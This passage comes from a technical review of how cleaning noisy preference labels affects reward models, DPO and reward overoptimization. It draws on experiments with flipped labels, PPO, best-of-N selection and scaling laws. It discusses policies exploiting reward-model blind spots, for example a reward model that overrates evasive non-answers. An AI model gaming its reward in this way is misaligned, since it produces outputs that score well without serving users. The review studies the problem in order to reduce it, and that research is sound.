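Experiments with injected noise strongly favor flipping, because it repairs every wrong label that the experimenters created. *PLC-DPO* argues, based partly on such tests, that filtering wastes useful information. During training, its method uses each pair's margin to estimate how likely it is that the label is correct, the label is flipped, or the pair is a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. Luo and colleagues compared this method with their own, RW-DPO, on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives win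 rates against a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Both methods seem to cancel the damage from wrong labels. But Luo and colleagues calculated that, with 20 percent of labels flipped, the flipped pairs received 20 percent of PLC-DPO's total correction at the end of training, the same share they would get if it chose pairs at random. PLC-DPO also beat ordinary DPO when no flips were injected. Much of its benefit may therefore come from making training less aggressive in general, rather than from fixing particular labels.

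RW-DPO was somewhat more accurate, but only 26 to 51 percent of the labels it flagged were wrong. Flipping them all would, at best, have corrected about as many labels as it made wrong. Luo and colleagues had the method reduce the weight of suspect pairs instead. In simulations where only clear-cut comparisons had wrong labels, 91 percent of the flagged labels were wrong, which is high enough for flipping to make sense.

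The studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues tested reward models on benchmarks whose pairs, they say, mostly have a strong preference signal. Such tests favor training data with clear, consistent labels and show little about contested pairs. PrefCleanBench measured policies and trained no final reward models, so its results favoring discarding may not carry over fully to reward model training.

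Developers who compare flipping and discarding only by accuracy on held-out pairs could also miss a difference in the reward model's margins, which affects the policy during training. In *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping 16 percent of the labels halved the smaller reward model's average margin, and swapping 33 percent halved the larger one's, while accuracy changed much less. Two datasets with 10 and 16 percent wrong labels, like those in the first example, could therefore produce reward models with similar accuracy but different margins.

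## Whether cleaned data reduces overoptimization

A reward model's accuracy on test pairs doesn't show whether cleaning its data prevents overoptimization, because a policy in training soon writes responses unlike those in any preference dataset. Few experiments have directly tested whether cleaning helps. Pan and colleagues nevertheless treat the link as established, arguing that policies exploit the blind spots that a reward model develops when it memorizes labeling errors.

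### What a decisive test would measure

Testing whether cleaned data reduces overoptimization requires three reward models that differ only in their training data. One trains on the uncleaned dataset, one on the cleaned dataset, and one on a random subset of the uncleaned dataset that is as large as the cleaned one. Without the random subset, experimenters can't separate the benefit of removing wrong labels from the benefit of training on fewer pairs. In the PPO experiments by Lin and colleagues, Mistral-7B's win rate was 4.5 points higher with the best random subset than with all the data.

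Experimenters would then train a policy against each reward model and plot its gold reward against its KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model. For reinforcement learning, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the results fit

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL.

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model. The gain at d = 1 equals α, and β determines how quickly further movement stops increasing R. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where R equals βd, and R falls back to zero at e times that distance.

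The table uses invented coefficients to show how cleaning could change the curve.

| Training data | α | β | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at KL = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 1.0 | 0.40 | 20 | 1.79 | 0.79 |
| Cleaned, α rises | 1.1 | 0.40 | 33 | 2.30 | 1.79 |
| Cleaned, β falls | 1.0 | 0.36 | 35 | 2.13 | 1.71 |
| Cleaned, both rise | 1.1 | 0.44 | 20 | 1.97 | 0.87 |
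| Cleaned, both fall | 0.8 | 0.28 | 41 | 1.79 | 1.55 |

A higher α or a lower β raises the peak and moves it to a higher KL, which would count as success. If both coefficients rise in proportion, the policy improves but starts to decline at the same KL. If both fall as in the last row, the decline starts at a higher KL, but the policy needs twice the KL to reach the same gold reward. The cleaned-data curve would also have to beat the random-subset curve before the gain could be credited to cleaner labels.

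Real annotator mistakes make the gold reward harder to define. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their gold model to label the training data, so there were no annotator mistakes to clean. A test on real mistakes needs a standard from outside the dataset, such as careful human judgments or answers that a program can check, and it should be independent of the detector.

None of the cleaning studies discussed so far ran this whole test on annotators' own errors, and possibly nobody has. PrefCleanBench trained policies without a separate reward model, so it couldn't show a reward model's score rising while gold reward fell. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured gold reward at each KL with both clean and noisy labels, but the labels came from a gold model, not annotators. The table shows which parts of the test the closest studies covered.

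| Study | Natural errors | Random subset | Policy trained against a reward model | Gold reward at each KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Not needed for flipping | Yes | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang, Jing and colleagues, easiest half of the data | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 30% injected flips | No | Not needed | Yes | No |
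| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Aouad and colleagues | No | Not needed | No | Yes |

### Steadier training with denoised labels

Wang and colleagues trained policies with PPO against five reward models. One was trained on the original HH-RLHF labels and another with the suspect labels flipped. The other three were trained with an adaptive margin, which requires a larger score difference on pairs with a larger mean margin across the ten preliminary models. Of these three, one used the original labels, one used flipped labels for the suspect pairs, and one used smoothed labels for those pairs.

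PPO usually includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting model. Wang and colleagues left it out to expose differences between the reward models. Late in training, KL divergence rose rapidly and erratically with the two reward models trained on the original labels, but steadily with the three trained with suspect labels flipped or smoothed. The perplexity of the policies' outputs followed the same pattern.

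Erratic movement in KL may mean that a policy has found responses the reward model overrates and is abruptly shifting toward them. But a policy can also get worse steadily. KL is the horizontal axis of the overoptimization curve, so these runs show how fast each policy moved along that axis but don't measure how good the policy was at each point.

GPT-4-turbo compared the policies' final responses. All four modified reward models led to large improvements over the baseline on aggressive prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The improvements were smaller on 100 helpfulness prompts, where sampling error alone is about five percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that labels on harmful prompts are especially noisy, and that helpfulness and harmlessness may also conflict in the policy.

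The adaptive margin alone improved harmlessness without changing any labels, even though its KL was erratic, so steady training can't be the whole explanation. But this method does partly discount suspect labels, because it changes a pair's gradient weight from σ(−m) to σ(μ − m), where μ is the mean margin from the preliminary models. In the earlier example of 90 good pairs at a margin of +2 and 10 bad ones at −2, every pair has a weight of 0.5 when its margin equals μ, so the bad pairs supply 10 percent of the total weight instead of 45 percent.

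Some of the gain on harmful prompts may come from more frequent refusals. In one of the high-loss HH-RLHF pairs that Zhang, Jing and colleagues print, the chosen response explains how to steal a neighbor's jewelry, and in another it suggests where to hide evidence. The rejected responses refuse to help. Flipping such labels teaches the reward model to favor refusals more consistently, whether the original annotators made a mistake or were judging only helpfulness.

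### Training on the easiest pairs

Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained reward models on the robust, non-robust and ambiguous halves of HH-RLHF, then trained a policy against each with PPO. GPT-4 judged the policies' responses, apparently against reference answers from supervised training data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Reward model's training data | Helpfulness, won / lost | Harmlessness, won / lost |
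|---|---|---|
| Robust half (lowest loss) | 40.7 / 21.6 | 64.3 / 17.7 |
| Full dataset | 32.0 / 25.0 | 40.3 / 20.7 |
| Non-robust half (highest loss) | 20.3 / 30.0 | 34.0 / 20.0 |
| Ambiguous half (most variable loss) | 25.3 / 47.4 | 23.3 / 18.0 |

Using only the robust half increased the difference between wins and losses by 12 points on helpfulness and 27 points on harmlessness. Harmlessness also improved more in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. The experiment had no random half for comparison, but the random subsets used by Lin and colleagues changed win rates by less than five points. A smaller dataset alone is therefore unlikely to explain the harmlessness gain, though this is less certain for the helpfulness gain.

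Wrong labels may not be the main reason that the robust half did better. They should be most common in the non-robust half, yet the ambiguous half produced a much worse policy on helpfulness. Many ambiguous pairs are near-ties that even people find hard to judge. A reward model trained on near-ties has to base its scores on incidental differences between responses, and PPO may then amplify those differences just as it amplifies labeling mistakes. If so, removing near-ties could matter as much as removing wrong labels.

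In a separate experiment, Zhang, Jing and colleagues tested for overoptimization directly. They trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model on clean labels and another on the same labels with 30 percent randomly flipped, and used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project as the gold reward. PPO steadily improved the policy with clean labels, but with flipped labels the gold reward fell late in training and the policy moved further from its starting model. The final policies had win rates of 74.3 percent with clean labels and 48.7 percent with flipped labels.

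This is the most direct evidence that wrong labels worsen overoptimization, but the experimenters plotted gold reward against training time instead of KL. On the invented uncleaned curve above, gold reward is 1.78 at KL 16 and 1.35 at KL 64. A policy whose KL rises faster can therefore have lower gold reward at the same training step, even if both policies follow the same curve. The noisy reward model may have had a worse curve, or its policy may just have reached a higher KL on a similar one. Either way, a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps gets lower gold reward.

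The experiment also added random errors instead of removing natural ones, so it shows how much a perfect detector could help with uniform noise at that rate. A real detector misses some errors and removes some correct labels, and annotators' mistakes are probably less uniform.

### Skywork's downstream tests

Liu and colleagues tested the Skywork-Reward-V2 models with best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses. Selecting from more responses moves the output distribution further from the starting model's, with a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N.

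The tests measured correctness on five tasks with known answers, which avoided relying on a second reward model that might share the first one's biases. Accuracy kept rising with N for every V2 model on every task, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. That model was trained on the same 26 million cleaned pairs as the other standard V2 models, so clean data did not guarantee improvement. The curves show that the V2 models withstand selection well, but not how much of this is due to cleaning, because the reward models in the comparison also differed in size, starting model and training data.

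Liu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two language models against old and new Skywork reward models. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks of open-ended tasks.

| Reward model | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older 8B Llama model | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older 27B Gemma model | 34.4 | 49.0 |
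| V2, 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The Llama policy trained with the older 8B reward model scored below the supervised model, which could be a sign of overoptimization. The V2 model of the same size raised the score by 7.7 points. Even the 4B V2 model did better than the older 27B model, so larger reward models don't explain the improvement.

It could come from more data, though. The older models were trained on roughly 80,000 pairs and V2 on 26 million. Those 80,000 pairs were also curated, so this is not a comparison of cleaned and uncleaned versions of one dataset. Curation probably made the extra data useful, since uncurated pairs barely raised benchmark scores in the experiments described earlier. But Liu and colleagues did not train policies against the reward models from those experiments, and a single score per policy can't show whether that policy had passed its peak.

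### Evidence that random errors do little damage

Cleaning can't prevent much overoptimization if wrong labels cause little of it, and reward models often tolerate randomly flipped labels well. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* flipped 30 percent of the labels in four datasets and trained four reward models on each. The models kept between 78.9 and 95.4 percent of their peak accuracy.

These percentages understate the drop in accuracy, because random guessing is already right half the time. If accuracy with clean labels was 70 percent, keeping 95.4 percent of it leaves about 67 percent. Keeping 78.9 percent of it, as Llama2-7B did on HH-RLHF, leaves about 55 percent, so the model loses about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

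Robustness also depends on the dataset. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for the standard reward models in the tests by Zhang, Jing and colleagues.

| Training data | No injected flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8 | 70.2 | 66.5 |
| Skywork's curated 80,000 pairs | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |

Flipping 20 percent of the labels lowered the score by less than one point on HH-RLHF and by more than 14 points on the Skywork data. The HH-RLHF model had less room to fall, since it started only 16.5 points above chance. Cleaning may therefore bring larger gains when the rest of the data is good. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* instead proposes that better datasets can tolerate more noise, which does not fit the Skywork result.

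*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports strong robustness to label noise. Its reward model learns from seven possible labels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". With 25 percent of the labels replaced by random ones, the model performed as well as it did with the original labels. However, only about 11 percent of pairs ended up with the wrong winner, because just three of the seven labels favor the other response. The model also used a loss function designed for graded labels, and a standard Bradley–Terry model might tolerate the noise less well.

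Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, offer a theoretical explanation for methods like DPO. They assume that two types of example form separate clusters in the model's internal representations and that labels flip at random with probability ε. Under further conditions on the data and the length of training, the error rate on new pairs stays near zero as long as ε is below

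1/2 − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N),

where N is the number of pairs, γ measures how concentrated each cluster is, and C is a constant. If C is 1 and γ is 1, training on 10,000 pairs can tolerate flips up to about 41 percent. If γ is only 0.1, the formula gives no guarantee for 10,000 pairs, while for 160,000 it allows about 32 percent. Random noise is therefore easy to average out when preferences are distinct and data is plentiful. The result doesn't cover errors that follow a pattern.

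All of these results concern accuracy or benchmark scores. Aouad and colleagues instead measured gold reward, the score given by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the large model, then used each one to select from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random according to the Bradley–Terry probability, which changed 33.6 percent of the labels.

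Their theory treats optimization as a search for the best of many responses whose rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The highest of n such rewards is about σ√(2 log n) above average. A dataset of M comparisons gives information about at most 2M responses, and a policy with a limited KL budget K can only concentrate so much on the best ones. The largest possible gain in gold reward is therefore about

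σ √(2 min{K, log(pM)}),

where p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The upper limit is the same with clean and noisy labels, although noisy labels may need more data to approach it.

In the experiments, peak gold reward followed the square root of log M closely with clean labels and nearly as closely with noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, the fit explained 99 percent of the variation with clean labels and 95 percent with noisy labels. A good fit shows only the shape of the relationship, so peak reward could still be lower with noisy labels.

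We can estimate that drop with the rough rule from the previous section. If flips are random, 300,000 labels with 33.6 percent wrong carry about as much information as 32,000 correct ones. Since gold reward grows only with the square root of the logarithm, losing about nine tenths of the information would lower the peak by about 9 percent if p is 1, and by about 20 percent if p is one in a thousand. The KL budget at which the policy should stop would fall by about 2.2 for any p. By the same law, discarding a fifth of the original pairs would lower the peak by less than 1 percent if p is 1, so even imprecise filtering would do little harm.

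These estimates suggest a modest benefit from cleaning random errors. The label errors in the experiment were also unusually benign because they came from the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, which mostly changes labels on near-ties and never makes the worse response more likely to win. Selecting the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL of only about 8. Policies trained with PPO can move much further, and damage from false features would be easiest to see at those larger distances.

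### Why accuracy can miss the damage

A reward model can predict held-out preferences with very low error and still produce a policy that performs poorly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this result in simulated control tasks. The reward models had relied on features that correlated with good behavior in the data but didn't cause it. Noise in the preferences was one of the factors that made this worse.

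A reward model can make an error that best-of-N selection exploits but that barely lowers its accuracy. Suppose one in every 1,000 responses from the starting model is a sympathetic non-answer, and the reward model scores these above everything else. Only about 0.2 percent of random response pairs contain one, so the error can lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. Best-of-N selection, however, picks a non-answer whenever the N samples include one, which happens about 63 percent of the time when N is 1,000.

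| Responses to choose from (N) | KL | Chance of selecting a non-answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | More than 99.9% |

Random flips can create such mistakes where there is little data. If a type of response appears in only five training pairs and each label has a 30 percent chance of being flipped, at least three of the five labels will be wrong 16 percent of the time. At a 10 percent flip rate, this happens less than 1 percent of the time. A large dataset contains many rare types of response, so at 30 percent a reward model could learn the wrong preference for quite a few of them. These errors would barely affect accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but policy training would reinforce any response that exploited them. This could explain why the gold reward fell in Zhang, Jing and colleagues' experiment with 30 percent random flips,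 even though average accuracy is often robust to flips.

Cleaning may not fix these cases, because a margin-based detector trained on the same five labels would flag the two correct ones as mislabeled. An outside judge or a person with the right tools could catch the error, but only if the pairs they check include some from that rare group.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives similar scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. A less accurate model that spreads its scores more widely can produce better results in the same training time. Wrong labels shrink the differences between scores, so cleaning might help a policy learn faster without changing how the reward model ranks responses. Faster learning wouldn't by itself mean less overoptimization,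 because the policy could also reach its peak and decline sooner.

### How cleaning could make overoptimization worse

Label noise can make reward models less overconfident. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* measured calibration error, the average gap between the probability a model assigns to a preference and how often that preference is correct. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, this error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30 percent of them flipped.

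Flipped labels limit how confident a reward model can become. In the 70–30 example, random flips held the ideal margin for a unanimous preference at 0.85. Removing wrong labels raises this limit, but removing sincere minority labels also inflates margins. A model that gives every preference a probability of one half can be perfectly calibrated but is useless for training, so better calibration is not always an improvement.

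Larger score differences move the policy further under the same KL penalty. PPO with this penalty maximizes the average reward minus η times the KL divergence, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving η. In the earlier example of a 90 percent preference, 20 percent random flips cut the ideal margin from 2.2 to 1.0. If cleaning raised every pair's margin back by the same factor, a developer who kept the old η would in effect have cut the penalty by more than half, and the policy could move past its peak only because η was left unchanged.

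Many PPO implementations rescale rewards, which weakens this effect. The effect also doesn't explain the result of the experiment with 30 percent flips, where the policy moved further with the noisy reward model even though noise should have shrunk the score differences. Still, when developers compare cleaned and uncleaned data at the same η, the strength of optimization may differ as well as the data.

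A reward model's confidence is most harmful when the model is wrong. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a standard Bradley–Terry model on HelpSteer2 and examined its 433 errors on RewardBench. It scored the worse response an average of 3.8 points above the better one, with some gaps as large as 20 points. Their own model made 282 errors with an average gap of 0.5. Part of that difference may reflect a smaller reward scale, because their method penalizes large thresholds between preference levels. But a standard model can make extreme errors even without injected noise, and these would strongly reward a policy for producing bad responses.

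Filtering too heavily for clear preferences may encourage such errors. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on only the 10% of pairs with the highest mean margins, it learned surface patterns. Smoothing the labels kept the training loss from reaching zero and significantly improved performance. Adding an adaptive margin to ordinary labels helped only slightly, because the score differences on these pairs were already large. Nearly all the labels on these pairs agreed with GPT-4's, so the problem was probably overconfidence on easy pairs rather than mislabeling.

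Label smoothing restores a limit on confidence without adding wrong labels. If the training target is 90 percent instead of 100 percent, the ideal margin for a clear preference is 2.2. But smoothing helped on only one of three datasets that Zhang, Jing and colleagues tested without injected flips. It raised RewardBench accuracy from 66.5 to 69.8 for models trained on HH-RLHF, but lowered it from 71.8 to 70.9 on UltraFeedback and from 83.9 to 81.5 on Skywork's curated pairs. Accuracy fell most on Skywork, the cleanest dataset, where smoothing would also have the most overconfidence to prevent. These tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether smoothing would improve gold reward on that dataset at a high KL.
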